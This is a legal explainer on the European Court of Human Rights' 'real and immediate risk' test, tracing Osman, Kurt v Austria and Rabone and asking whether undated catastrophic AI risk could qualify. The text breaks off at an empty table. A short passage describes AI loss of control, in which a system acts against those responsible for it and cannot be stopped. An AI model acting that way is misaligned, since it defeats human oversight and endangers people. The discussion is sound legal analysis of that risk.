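# What counts as an immediate risk to life after Kurt v Austria, and whether undated AI catastrophe can qualify

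## The duty to protect life from known threats

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has violated it. Article 2 protects the right to life. It restricts killing by the state, and the Court has interpreted it as also requiring states to prevent some killings by others. When authorities know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate" risk to someone's life, they must take practical steps against it. The Court has never defined "immediate" precisely, and in *Kurt v Austria* (15 June 2021) it applied the word flexibly to domestic violence. This raises the question of whether "immediate" can also cover dangers that exist now but have no predictable date, such as the danger that an AI system kills people on a very large scale.

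### What Article 2 requires

Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." Its next sentence prohibits intentional killing, except to carry out a court's death sentence for a crime punishable by death. A second paragraph allows for deaths that result from force "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend a person from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to lawfully put down a riot or insurrection. States may suspend many Convention rights in wartime or a public emergency, but they may suspend this one only for deaths from lawful acts of war.

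The conditions about risk, knowledge and timing do not appear in that text. Judges derived them from its opening sentence, which they read as requiring states to take "appropriate steps" to safeguard life as well as forbidding them to take it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which is prepared by the Court's Registry and does not bind the judges, divides this positive obligation into two duties.

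The framework duty is the state's duty to have laws, regulation and supervision that protect life in general. Against violent crime, that means criminal law that deters, with police and courts to enforce it. The Court has also applied the obligation to protect life to hospitals, dangerous industries, roads, building sites and even a playground. The operational duty is narrower and more demanding: the state must take practical steps against a particular known threat, for example by arresting a suspect or guarding a likely victim. (Article 2 also obliges states to investigate suspicious deaths, a separate matter.)

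A state can breach Article 2 without breaching the operational duty. In *Kotilainen and Others v Finland* (2020), police let a student keep his gun even though his internet postings, which contained no specific threat, cast doubt on his fitness to own one. He then carried out a school shooting. The Court found no breach of the operational duty, but it held that the authorities had failed in a special duty of diligence, which applied because firearms are so dangerous.

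### The Osman case

The European Court of Human Rights set out the conditions for the operational duty in a case about a fatal shooting in London. *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) describes how a schoolteacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He photographed the boy, gave him money and presents, and followed home a classmate, Leslie Green, whose friendship with Ahmet he resented. Sexual graffiti about the two boys appeared near the school, and their files went missing from its office. In April 1987 Paget-Lewis changed his name to Paul Ahmet Yildirim Osman. The school's staff and the police met five times that spring.

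Between May and November someone threw a brick through the Osmans' window, burst their car's tyres, smashed its windscreen and jammed their front door lock with superglue. In December Paget-Lewis's car hit a van carrying Leslie Green. The van's driver recalled him saying that in a few months he would be "doing life". The following week he talked to education officials about the deputy headmaster, whom he blamed for the loss of his job. One official later remembered him threatening to do "a sort of Hungerford", a reference to a mass shooting that August. Police went to arrest him for criminal damage on 17 December, but he was not at home. After that they did little beyond listing him as wanted on the national police computer. In January he stole a shotgun. On 7 March 1988 he killed Ahmet's father, Ali, and seriously wounded Ahmet, then drove to the deputy headmaster's home, wounded him and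 killed his son. He asked the arresting officers why they had not stopped him, saying he had given them all the warning signs.

Ali's widow and Ahmet argued that the police had failed to protect the family. To decide the claim, the Court laid down what lawyers now call the Osman test. Its parts are these:

- The authorities "knew or ought to have known" of the risk at the time. Ignorance is no defence if they should have found out, which is what lawyers mean by constructive knowledge.
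- The risk to life was "real and immediate". The Court did not explain either adjective.
- The danger was to "an identified individual or individuals" and came from the criminal acts of a third party. In the original version of the test, then, the authorities must be able to tell in advance who is under threat.
- The authorities failed to take measures within their powers which, "judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid that risk". They need not do what the law forbids them to do, and respect for a suspect's own rights limits what they can do.
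- The duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden". The Court's reasons were the difficulty of policing, the unpredictability of human conduct, and the need to choose priorities with limited resources.

The British government argued that a state should be liable only for gross dereliction or wilful disregard of its duty, and only where the authorities had assumed responsibility for the person's safety. The Court rejected the standard of gross negligence or wilful disregard as too rigid for such a basic right. An applicant need only show that the authorities did not do all that could reasonably be expected of them.

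### Why the family lost

The Court rejected the Article 2 claim even on that more generous standard, by seventeen votes to three. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they reached the Court, had reached the same conclusion by ten votes to seven.

The European Court of Human Rights considered what the police could fairly have concluded at each point, and found that the applicants had not identified "any decisive stage" at which the police knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the Osmans. In spring 1987 nobody had suggested that Ahmet's life was in danger, so it was not unreasonable for the police to leave the matter to the school. A psychiatrist then saw Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, and the judges thought it unfair to expect police officers to spot a danger that the psychiatrist had not. The vandalism threatened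 nobody's life, and no evidence linked Paget-Lewis to it. His December remarks were cryptic, and the deputy headmaster and Leslie Green were more likely targets. The Court was also not convinced that searching his home, seeking his detention in hospital or looking harder for him that winter would have removed the threat.

The Court did find a violation of the family's right of access to a court, because English courts had struck out their negligence claim under a rule that shielded the police from such suits. It awarded them £10,000 each.

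*Osman* is less useful for defining "immediate" than its fame suggests. The claim failed because the police had no good reason to think that the attacker would try to kill the family, so the judges never had to decide how soon an expected killing must be to count as immediate.

### The victim, the remedy and the reason for immediacy

Later judgments loosened the requirement of an identified victim. In *Mastromatteo v Italy* (2002), prisoners on leave had killed a stranger, and the Court applied the *Osman* test even though the risk was to the public at large. By 2021, in *Ribcheva and Others v Bulgaria*, the Court was describing a separate branch of the duty for victims who cannot be identified in advance. Its examples were violent prisoners on release, a mentally disturbed person with a known tendency to violence, and a terrorist group suspected of planning to attack unknown civilian targets.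 In *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, Stoyanova (2023) objects that this is a list of past cases with no principle behind it. She suggests that a known source of danger can sometimes provide the link to the state that a known victim provided in *Osman*.

The causation condition has a fairly modest threshold. In *A.P. v. Austria* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a conscript who died during a "heat march" on military service. His parent lost because the evidence did not show that the missing precautions would have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". This test requires a real chance that the precautions would have made a difference, not proof that the victim would have lived.

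Stoyanova explains the immediacy condition by what the state must do once the duty arises. Protective measures often restrict somebody's liberty or privacy, and such restrictions are easier to justify when a specific person may soon be harmed. It is also easier to accept that a measure will help when it is aimed at one threat against one person. Both justifications weaken as the risk becomes more diffuse. She allows an exception where the danger to the public is very high and many people may come to harm. Restrictions may then be reasonable even though no individual victim can be identified.

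### Effort, not outcome

A death does not by itself prove a breach. In *Kurt*, the European Court of Human Rights called the operational duty one of means and not of result. If the police had seen the danger in 1988 and posted a competent guard at the Osmans' door, the state would not have been liable merely because Paget-Lewis got past the guard.

The Court also cautions against hindsight. Judges must assess the risk from what the authorities knew, or should have known, at the time, so officials who failed to look are not excused. Anyone who knows about the shooting will read the superglue, the change of name and the talk of "doing life" as steps towards it, but the officers had them as scattered reports, mixed in with denials and a reassuring psychiatric opinion.

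A complaint can also succeed without anyone having died. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, the Court has examined claims from people still alive and unharmed where it accepted that the threat to their lives was serious. One such claim came from applicants whom Hungary had excluded from a witness protection programme. A hazard is therefore not outside Article 2 merely because it has not yet caused harm.

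### What a Grand Chamber judgment is

*Osman* and *Kurt* are both judgments of a Grand Chamber, the European Court of Human Rights' largest bench for deciding cases. Most cases of any substance go to a committee of three judges or a Chamber of seven; the Grand Chamber now has seventeen. The Court's *Judicial formations & Administrative entities* explains that no application goes there directly. A Chamber may hand over a case that raises a serious question of interpretation or risks contradicting an earlier judgment, as happened in *Osman*. A party may also ask for a fresh examination within three months of a Chamber's judgment, and a panel of five judges decides whether to allow it. *Kurt* reached the Grand Chamber this way, after a Chamber had unanimously found no violation.

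*Kurt* formally binds only Austria, because Article 46 of the Convention, which Lexploria's *Binding force and execution of judgments* reproduces, obliges states to abide by final judgments in cases to which they are parties. Its practical weight is much greater. The Court regards its judgments as a means of developing the Convention's rules for every member state, and a Chamber that sees a conflict with earlier case-law can relinquish the case to the Grand Chamber instead of departing from that case-law itself. Within thirteen months of *Kurt*, Chambers had repeated its general principles on risk assessment in cases against Italy, Georgia and Bulgaria. But the Grand Chamber was deciding a domestic violence case when it discussed "immediate" in *Kurt*, so anyone who wants to apply that discussion to another kind of danger has to argue for the extension.

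### A danger without a date

An undated risk is one that exists now but whose moment of harm nobody can predict. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system causes deaths on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that people use the system for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that the system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Catastrophic AI risk may well be undated, because an official could have good evidence that a system is capable of mass killing but no basis for naming the year.

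The facts of *Osman* include an undated threat. In December 1987 Leslie Green told a detective that Paget-Lewis had vowed to "get him", be it in "thirty days or thirty years". The Court did not have to rule on Leslie's position, but suppose that the threat was to kill him, that the police believed it, and that they had lawful means of stopping Paget-Lewis. They would then know who was in danger and from whom, but not when the attack would come. If "immediate" means that the attack is about to happen, the police owe Leslie no operational duty until Paget-Lewis seems ready to act, by which time they may be too late. If it means that the danger already exists and continues, the duty begins on the day they hear of the threat, even if the attack might be thirty years away.

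The same choice between meanings of "immediate" would arise if a government had credible evidence that an AI system already in use could help someone kill thousands of people. If the other conditions of the Osman test were met, that choice would determine whether the government had to act against that system now or could rely on its general regulation of AI.

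## What the Grand Chamber said about immediate risk

In *Kurt*, the Grand Chamber did not choose between those two meanings. It accepted that a risk to life from domestic violence can be immediate even if nobody can predict exactly when or where the attack will come, because such violence tends to get worse. Its remarks on the word "immediate" are in paragraphs 175 and 176 of the judgment.

### From the first barring order to the killing

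According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kurt v. Austria* (2021), Senay Kurt called the police on 10 July 2010. She had bruises on her arm and told them her husband, E., had been beating her for years. The police issued a barring order that kept him away from the family's flat and her parents' flat for fourteen days, and he seems to have obeyed it. In January 2011 a criminal court convicted him of causing bodily harm and making dangerous threats, and gave him a suspended three-month sentence. Ms Kurt had refused to testify. E. had voluntarily gone into hospital for a gambling addiction and mental health problems, and she had decided to give him another chance.

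He started gambling again in February 2012. She later told the police that from the start of March he had threatened her every day in the same few phrases, including "I will kill our children in front of you". On Saturday 19 May, during an argument about separating, he choked and raped her.

On the morning of Tuesday 22 May she filed for divorce, and at 1.05 p.m. she reported the rape, the choking and the death threats to the police. Officers photographed the marks on her throat and chin and found no gun registered in E.'s name. They questioned him and both children, and the children confirmed that he beat their mother and slapped them. At 5.15 p.m. the police issued a second two-week barring order, again covering the two flats, and took his keys. Austrian law did not then allow them to include the children's school. That evening the prosecutor on duty opened criminal proceedings but left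 E. at liberty.

On 24 May E. went to the police station to ask whether he could contact his children, and the officers saw no sign of aggression. His suicide note, dated the same day, showed that he had planned to kill both children. On 25 May he went to the school and asked his son's teacher, who knew nothing of the family's troubles, if he could speak to the boy alone. E. shot his son in the head in the basement in front of the boy's sister, then killed himself in his car. The boy died two days later.

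Ms Kurt sued the Austrian state, arguing that the prosecutor should have had E. detained on 22 May. *Case of Kurt v. Austria* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights' earlier judgment in her case, explains why she lost. The St Pölten Regional Court found there had been no immediate risk to her son's life, because E. had never been aggressive in public, had never acted on his threats, had obeyed the first barring order and had cooperated with the police. She appealed with statistics showing that killings between partners are significantly more common while a couple is separating. The Vienna Court of Appeal held that such general knowledge was not decisive without specific information about E.

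### The argument over the word

The Strasbourg Chamber that first heard the case ruled against Ms Kurt on 4 July 2019, finding that the authorities could not have detected a real and immediate risk that E. was planning murder. Ratniece (2019), a former lawyer at the Court's Registry, criticised the Chamber for applying the Osman test in its original form. In *Talpis v Italy* (2017), another Chamber had added that authorities must assess the risk with the context of domestic violence in mind. A third Chamber repeated this in *Volodina v Russia*, a case about ill-treatment, five days after the *Kurt* judgment. Ratniece argued that national authorities could no longer be certain which standard to follow.

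Lətif Hüseynov, one of the seven judges in the Chamber, went further. In the *Concurring Opinion of Judge Hüseynov* (2019), he accepted the result but doubted whether the Osman test suits domestic violence. He reasoned that abuse is often continuous, so the authorities should respond to every act before it leads to something worse. In his view, the duty to protect life begins when the risk is "present, even if it is not imminent", and a state can breach that duty even where the risk "is not immediate". He treated "imminent" and "immediate" as synonyms and proposed requiring neither. He quoted Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who had written in a 2013 case that once the risk to the victim is immediate "it is often too late for the State to intervene".

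Hüseynov also mentioned a milder course, which was to keep the condition but interpret it flexibly. The Grand Chamber later did this.

Ms Kurt's lawyers argued to the Grand Chamber that the Court had designed the Osman test for single incidents, whereas she had lived with continuing abuse. The judges also received seven outside submissions, mostly from women's organisations, and two of the submissions proposed a different approach to immediacy.

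The first was a joint submission by the European Human Rights Advocacy Centre (EHRAC) and the campaign group Equality Now. Equality Now's *Third-party intervention in Kurt v. Austria (ECtHR)* (2020) presents it as an attempt to rethink what states owe to victims of domestic violence. The two organisations wanted to keep the word "immediate" and define it. As the European Court of Human Rights summarised their proposal, a threat would be immediate once the authorities had notice that it "had materialised in an incident of domestic violence and was ongoing". A victim's first report of repeated violence might be enough notice. On that definition, the threat to Ms Kurt arguably could have become immediate in July 2010, when she called and described years of beatings, nearly two years before the killing.

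D.i.Re, a network of Italian women's organisations, asked for a lower threshold. According to the Court's summary, it argued that victims' special vulnerability justified requiring the state to intervene at a "present risk" of violence instead of an "immediate risk". This would have changed the type of harm as well as the timing, from the risk to life required by the Osman test to a risk of violence. In its *Third-party intervention Kurt v. Austria* (2020), D.i.Re argued that a test informed by an understanding of violence against women would not overburden the authorities, because the causes and warning signs of such violence are now common knowledge. It also pointed out that the United Nations committee on discrimination against women does not require "a direct and immediate threat" to a victim's life or health before it treats gender-based violence as discrimination.

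### Paragraph 175: why domestic violence is different

In paragraph 175, the Grand Chamber wrote that authorities applying the immediacy condition to domestic violence should take account of how such cases differ from "incident-based situations" like *Osman*. The rest of the paragraph explains the difference.

The Court said that domestic violence often comes in repeated cycles that grow more frequent, intense and dangerous. It referred to EHRAC and Equality Now, and to GREVIO, the expert group that monitors the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. GREVIO's *Third Party Intervention* (2020) describes a cycle of three phases. First, tension builds, with threats and verbal aggression. A violent attack follows. Then the abuser expresses regret, and the victim often forgives him and withdraws any complaint. On this account, a quiet period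 is poor evidence that the danger has passed, because it is part of the cycle. Ms Kurt's decision to forgive her husband after his hospital treatment fits this description.

The Court next turned to Article 52 of the Istanbul Convention, under which authorities must have the power to order an abuser out of the home in situations of "immediate danger". The treaty's official commentary, the Explanatory Report, treats danger as immediate when harm is imminent or when it "has already materialised and is likely to happen again". Past violence and a likelihood of more are therefore enough, and nobody has to estimate when the next attack will come.

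The Grand Chamber noted that the Explanatory Report clarifies "immediate" as Article 52 uses the term, and it cited this definition as one reason among several for paying attention to the features of domestic violence. It did not adopt the definition as the meaning of "immediate" in Article 2. Doing so would have brought Article 2 much closer to covering dangers that exist now and have no predictable date.

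There are good reasons for that caution. An order under Article 52 of the Istanbul Convention excludes someone from a home for a limited period, and GREVIO told the Court that the "immediate danger" it requires can be a danger of any violence, need not be high, and does not depend on a history of abuse. Article 2 concerns risks to life, so a definition suited to a two-week exclusion from a home may be too loose for deciding when a state is responsible for a death. The judges were using the Istanbul Convention to help interpret Article 2, but it did not bind Austria at the time of the killing because it entered into force there in August 2014.

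In paragraph 175, the Grand Chamber cited earlier cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found that men who had already been violent at home posed a significant risk of attacking again, possibly with fatal results. It added that an abuser's behaviour may become more predictable when the violence is clearly escalating. This weakens one of the reasons given in *Osman* for limiting the operational duty, namely that human conduct is unpredictable. If research shows that certain conduct tends to follow a known course, the police have less reason to say they could not have foreseen an attack.

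The Court concluded that authorities must take this general knowledge and research into account when assessing the risk of escalation, even after issuing a barring order. This is hard to reconcile with how the Vienna Court of Appeal treated the separation statistics. Statistics alone still cannot establish a risk. In a concurring opinion joined by seven of the other nine judges in the majority, Judge Koskelo gave the example of a parent's contact with a child. She wrote that violence between partners may increase the danger to their children, but that this general factor cannot justify cutting off contact without concrete signs of danger in the particular family.

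### Paragraph 176: flexibility and its limit

In paragraph 176, the Court said that the term "immediate" "does not lend itself to a precise definition" and offered two of its earlier cases as guidance.

In *Opuz v Turkey* (2009), the applicant's husband had killed her mother. The authorities knew of six reported episodes of violence and knew that the violence was escalating. The husband had also been wandering around the property with knives and guns. The Court found it "obvious" that he posed a risk of further violence, and in *Kurt* the Grand Chamber described the killing as "imminent and foreseeable".

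The events in *Talpis* unfolded much faster. The police had to intervene twice in one night against a husband who was drunk and had a police record. The Court held that they should have known he was a real risk to his wife, "the imminent materialisation of which could not be excluded". This wording sets different standards for "real" and "immediate" in the Osman test. The police should have known that the risk was real, but for timing it was enough that they could not rule out an attack soon. This is much easier for an applicant to prove than an attack that was about to happen.

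In its main statement on the subject, drawn from these cases, the European Court of Human Rights said it had already applied "immediate risk" in "a more flexible manner" than in traditional *Osman*-type situations. It had taken into account how domestic violence usually escalates, "even if the exact time and place of an attack could not be predicted".

The word "already" suggests that the judges thought they were describing their existing practice. Weinberger (2021), a lawyer for one of the intervening groups, similarly sees the new principles as a more concrete version of what *Talpis* established. The seven dissenting judges, by contrast, called the general principles in the judgment "to some extent, novel".

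The statement also relaxes only what the authorities must be able to predict, and the risk must still be immediate. It refers to the *exact* time of an attack, and police who cannot name the day may still have good reason to expect violence within weeks. The Court used the word "imminent" in describing both of its examples, and in both the attacker was close to the victim and visibly dangerous. Neither case shows that the operational duty covers a threat as open-ended as the one Leslie Green reported in *Osman*.

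The Court justified its flexible approach to immediacy with evidence that domestic violence tends to escalate, which gives the authorities reason to expect serious harm before they can say when it will come. Flexibility about a danger that shows no sign of growing would need another justification.

Immediately after allowing for flexibility, the Court repeated that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. Austrian police issued 7,647 barring orders in 2012, each because officers expected a dangerous attack. If every order also meant an immediate risk to life for as long as the danger lasted, the police would owe life-saving measures to thousands of households at once, some of them for years.

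The European Court of Human Rights' *Overview of the Court's case-law 2021* (2022), a summary that does not bind the judges, divides the principles in *Kurt* into those that apply to the operational duty generally and those that concern domestic violence. The general part covers the need to assess the nature and level of the risk, and the rule that the duty is one of means. The flexible approach to immediacy appears only in the part on domestic violence. An argument for extending it to another kind of risk would therefore have to show that the risk resembles domestic violence in the respects that mattered to the Court.

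### "Present and continuing" is not the Court's phrase

The phrase "present and continuing" comes from courts in the United Kingdom and does not appear in the Grand Chamber's reasoning in *Kurt*.

The Grand Chamber kept the words "real and immediate" when it summarised its principles in paragraph 190. The terms "present risk" (paragraph 156) and "ongoing" (paragraph 146) come from its summaries of what the interveners wanted, though they are easy to mistake for the Court's own test. Paragraph 175 cites paragraph 146 only for the observation that domestic violence comes in escalating cycles, and does not adopt the definition proposed by EHRAC and Equality Now. The Court did not discuss either proposal or explain why it left it out, so it would be going too far to say that it considered and rejected the idea of a present risk.

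The difference in wording will often have no practical effect. If a man's violence is escalating, the risk he poses is present and continuing, and it is also likely to count as immediate under paragraph 176. The wording matters when a danger is real and lasting but nothing suggests that the harm is getting closer. A duty based on present and continuing risk would already apply in that case, whereas *Kurt* leaves open whether a duty arises.

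Judge Koskelo wrote in her separate opinion that one of the main issues is whether the authorities knew or should have known of "a lethal danger requiring immediate preventive measures". Here "immediate" describes the measures, not the harm. A danger with no known date could meet that description if the authorities had to act now for their action to work at all. But she does not develop the point, and the Grand Chamber does not put it that way in its own reasoning.

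### Detention requires a time, a place and a victim

The flexible approach does not extend to detaining someone to prevent a crime. Article 5 of the Convention, which protects liberty, lists the only grounds on which a state may detain anyone. In paragraphs 185 and 186, the European Court of Human Rights explained how strictly it interprets two of these grounds.

One ground for detention is to make a person fulfil a legal obligation. The obligation not to commit a crime is specific enough only if the authorities have sufficiently identified the place and time of the imminent offence and its potential victims. They must also have told the person which act to avoid, and the person must have shown himself unwilling to comply.

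Another ground allows detention when it is reasonably considered necessary to prevent an offence. The authorities must identify a concrete offence, again with a particular place, time and victim, and show convincingly that the person would in all likelihood have taken part in it. They may not use this ground as a general policy against people they consider dangerous. The Court has accepted preventive detention on these two grounds only for very short periods, four hours in *Ostendorf v Germany* and eight in *S., V. and A. v Denmark*.

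Detention before trial, which Ms Kurt wanted, requires a reasonable suspicion that the person has already committed an offence, and E. was suspected of rape. A court may consider the danger of further crimes when deciding whether to keep a suspect in custody, but preventing those crimes can only be a secondary effect of the detention.

Suppose the police know a man's violence is heading towards a killing but cannot tell when or where he will attack. They may owe his victim protection under paragraph 176, but paragraph 186 does not allow them to detain him merely to stop the attack, because they cannot specify it. The Grand Chamber accepted this gap between the two Articles, but said that authorities who cannot meet the national standard for pre-trial detention must still take less intrusive measures within their powers that match the level of risk.

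Commentators have also worried that a duty to protect life could push states into excessive coercion. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* considers this fear reasonable and treats the case as an example of the right to life conflicting with other interests that the Convention protects. Articles 2 and 5 were both at stake for the Austrian prosecutor on 22 May 2012. The strict rules on detention limit this danger, since a broader meaning of "immediate" in Article 2 does not widen police powers to detain.

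### The vote and the agreement behind it

The Grand Chamber held by ten votes to seven that Austria had not violated Article 2. It had never before considered the operational duty in a domestic violence case, according to *Kurt v Austria*, a note by the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex.

The majority found that the authorities had assessed the risk properly and could not have discerned a real and immediate risk to the boy's life. In its view, E.'s violence and threats had been aimed chiefly at his wife, even when he threatened to kill the children. Nothing had pointed to danger at the school, and it had not seemed likely that he would obtain a gun and kill his son there within days. The authorities had identified some risk of less serious violence to the children, and the majority considered the barring order an adequate response to that risk.

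Ms Kurt's claim failed because the majority found that the authorities had no sufficient sign of a deadly threat to her son, not because a known threat was too remote. The flexible reading of "immediate" therefore made no difference to the result, and the judgment does not show how long before an attack a known risk to life can begin to count.

The seven dissenters, who thought that Austria should have lost, disagreed with the majority about the facts and the quality of the police's risk assessment. They thought that a "real and imminent risk" to the children had been sufficiently discernible. But they wrote that they fully agreed with the general principles, and said that two explanations deserved particular attention, one of them the explanation of "imminence". The majority had been explaining the word "immediate", so the dissenters evidently saw no need to distinguish the two terms. As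 Weinberger points out, every judge of the Grand Chamber endorsed the principles, so paragraphs 175 and 176 have the support of all seventeen.

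## Choosing a working definition of immediate

The European Court of Human Rights has declined to define "immediate", so anyone deciding whether a danger qualifies needs a working definition. Courts have at different times treated a risk as immediate because the harm was about to happen, because the risk was present and continuing, or because violence was escalating. Under a fourth definition, which no court has adopted, a risk is immediate when the authorities must act now to prevent the harm. All four definitions cover a gunman at the door, but they lead to different results when the harm is months away or has no date.

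### Harm that is about to happen

In everyday English, an immediate risk is a risk of harm that is about to happen. *The challenge of risk assessment by the ECtHR* (Bouhon, 2020) interprets the Court's judgments in roughly this way, suggesting that a risk is immediate when the harm is so close in time that the danger is almost obvious. Bouhon points to cases about expelling people to countries where they may face ill-treatment, where the Court requires a "real risk" but not an "immediate" one. The omission makes sense if "immediate" refers to time, because the harm cannot be close while it still depends on a decision the state has yet to take. Bouhon concedes that the Court's usage is inconsistent.

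The Grand Chamber came close to this definition in *Fernandes de Oliveira v Portugal* (2019), which concerned a voluntary psychiatric patient who killed himself. According to Stoyanova, the Court found no violation because the patient had shown no worrying signs in the days before his death. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque dissented. He thought the patient's suicide attempt twenty-six days before his death, and the serious self-harm that followed it, were enough to make the risk immediate.

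The definition is easy to apply and keeps the state's burden small. But it cannot account for *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), in which methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed people living nearby. A report had described the danger almost two years before the explosion, and the Grand Chamber accepted that the danger was already immediate before that report. *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?* (Briggs, 2021) gives another example, *Olewnik-Cieplińska v Poland* (2019), in which kidnappers held a man for two years before killing him. The Court accepted that the risk to his life was immediate throughout.

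In both cases death could have come on any day, though nobody could say which. Stoyanova, citing a 2015 article by Ebert and Sijniensky, mentions a definition that seems to fit them, under which a risk is immediate if the authorities expected the harm to "materialize at any time". She presents this as narrower than "present and continuing", but whether it is depends on what "expected" means. Few dangers will qualify if the harm must be probable at every moment, but an undated risk qualifies from its first day if the harm need only be possible.

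### "Present and continuing"

The British definition comes from *Re W's Application* (2004), in which the High Court in Northern Ireland described a real risk as one that is "objectively verified" and an immediate risk as one that is "present and continuing". The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, approved that description in *In re Officer L* (2007).

New Law Journal's *TRIBUNAL—TRIBUNAL OF INQUIRY—WITNESS* (2007) summarises the case. Robert Hamill, a Catholic, died after a fight in Portadown in 1997, and his family said that police officers in a nearby Land Rover had done nothing to stop the attack. A public inquiry wanted officers to testify, and some asked for anonymity because they feared for their lives. The police knew of no specific threat to them, but dissident groups still posed a general threat to every officer. The inquiry asked whether testifying by name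 would materially increase the risk to each witness, and it refused all but one of the requests. The House of Lords held that this was the right question to ask.

The general threat was present and continuing in the ordinary sense of those words, yet none of the officers claimed that he already faced a real and immediate risk before giving evidence. Lord Carswell, who gave the leading speech, said that the threshold for such a risk was high and did not vary with the type of act in question. The House of Lords therefore did not mean to make the Osman test easy to satisfy when it approved "present and continuing".

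The phrase mattered more in *Rabone and another v Pennine Care NHS Trust*, which the UK Supreme Court decided on 8 February 2012. According to the judgment, Melanie Rabone was 24 and had severe depression. She tried to kill herself on 4 March 2005, cut both wrists on 31 March, and tied lamp flex round her neck on 11 April. She then agreed to enter hospital, where staff checked on her every fifteen minutes. Her father urged them not to let her home too soon. On 19 April her consultant allowed her two days' leave, and she hanged herself the next day.

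The hospital trust's own expert put the risk of suicide at about 5% on 19 April, after she left, 10% on 20 April and 20% on 21 April. The trial judge thought that this risk was real but not immediate, and gave no reasons. In the Supreme Court, the trust's barrister argued that an immediate risk must be imminent, a word that Lord Hope had used in an earlier case.

Lord Dyson rejected that argument. He was wary of explaining an ordinary word with other words, but thought that "present and continuing" captured the essence of "immediate". The risk must exist at the time of the alleged breach, not arise later. Melanie's risk existed when she left the hospital and grew while she was away, so it was immediate. He also held that a real risk need not be likely, as long as it is substantial or significant and not "remote or fanciful". The trust had breached Article 2 because no reasonable psychiatrist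 would have allowed the leave.

UK Human Rights Blog's *Rabone and the rights to life of voluntary mental health patients* (2012) welcomed the decision, arguing that an overly strict test could have left the operational duty with little practical effect. It considered the new threshold for a "real" risk low, but Briggs thinks that British courts set it too high. He cites a 2008 case in which a judge refused to treat the danger of moving elderly people between care homes as real because research had not shown a statistically demonstrable rise in deaths. The two views are compatible because a fairly small chance of death can be enough under *Rabone*, but a claimant may still struggle to prove that the chance exists.

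In *Rabone*, Melanie was due back in hospital after two days, so Lord Dyson did not have to decide whether a small risk spread over thirty years would be immediate. His definition of immediate as "present and continuing" is also broad, because most real risks fit it. It mainly excludes risks that have not yet arisen.

He supported it with *Opuz v Turkey*, in which the Strasbourg Court had referred to "a continuing threat". Nine years later, the Grand Chamber in *Kurt* cited the same case as an example of an attack that had been "imminent and foreseeable". *Opuz* does not clearly support either definition, because the threat in that case was both continuing and close.

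### Escalating violence, or a need to act now

The escalation definition comes from *Kurt*. Under this definition, a risk can be immediate because domestic violence tends to get worse. The whole Grand Chamber endorsed it, so it is the safest definition to rely on in Strasbourg, at least in domestic violence cases.

The "act now" definition is an inference from paragraph 8 of Judge Koskelo's concurring opinion in *Kurt*, where she refers to a lethal danger that requires immediate preventive measures. Under this definition, a risk is immediate if the authorities must act now to have a good chance of preventing the death, however distant the death might be. The inference has some further support in the same paragraph, where Judge Koskelo ties the required response to the risk and says that a failure to act can breach the duty only if it was causally relevant to that risk. If the authorities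 miss the last chance to act effectively, their failure clearly meets that condition.

The rest of the judgment gives this definition less support. In paragraphs 177 and 178, the European Court of Human Rights says that the authorities must first establish a real and immediate risk, and only then must they take measures to end the danger as quickly as possible. If "immediate" meant that the measures could not wait, the test for whether the duty exists would depend partly on what the duty requires. In paragraph 190, the Court also requires an immediate response to any allegation of domestic violence, before anyone has established whether a life is at risk, so it evidently distinguishes between an urgent response and an immediate risk.

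### Existence, timing and likelihood

The word "immediate" can conflate three questions: whether the source of the danger exists now, when the harm will come, and how likely the harm is within a given period. Suppose a man has a gun and plans to shoot a witness at a hearing next June. The source of the danger exists now and the harm has a date, but we would still have to assess how likely he is to carry out the plan.

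Lawyers differ on which of these questions "real" covers and which "immediate" covers. Stoyanova connects "real" with likelihood and "immediate" with timing, but notes that some writers have treated imminence as a matter of likelihood. Briggs thinks that in Strasbourg a "real" risk is simply one that exists. In *Rabone*, "real" concerned likelihood and "immediate" concerned existence, so neither word covered when the harm would come.

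Likelihood also means little unless one states the period. Let h be the chance that the harm happens in a given month if it has not happened already, and let T be the number of months. The chance P that it happens at some point in that time is:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The term 1 − h is the chance of getting through one month safely, and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through all T months. If the monthly risk is 2%, the chance of a safe year is 0.98^12, or about 78.5%. The chance of harm is therefore about 21.5% within a year and about 70% within five years. An official could truthfully describe the same danger as a 2% risk over one month or a 70% risk over five years.

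The judgment in *Rabone* does not make clear whether the expert's estimates were separate risks for each day or a running total. The chance of suicide over the three days was about 32% if they were separate risks, which is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80), and 20% if they were a running total.

The formula assumes that the monthly risk stays the same, but the risk rises when violence escalates. Suppose the risk that a man kills his wife starts at 0.5% a month and doubles every month. After six months the total risk is about 28%, and about three-quarters of it falls in the last two months. A constant risk of 2% a month, four times the starting risk in the first case, would total only 11% over six months. Evidence of escalation is therefore a good reason to act on a risk that still looks small.

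The formula also requires a known monthly risk. Suppose officials think it equally likely that a danger carries a 4% monthly risk and that it carries none. Applying the formula to the 2% average gives a 70% chance of harm over five years, but the chance is about 46%, because there is an even chance that the danger does not exist. The longer the period, the more the answer depends on how well officials understand the danger.

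### Two risks compared

Suppose two dangers each threaten one person's life. The first is undated, with a 2% risk every month and no sign of growth. The second is a 20% risk on a single known day a year from now, with no risk before or after. Over the year, the total risks are almost equal, at 21.5% and 20%.

| Definition of "immediate" | 2% a month, no date | 20% on a known day a year away |
|---|---|---|
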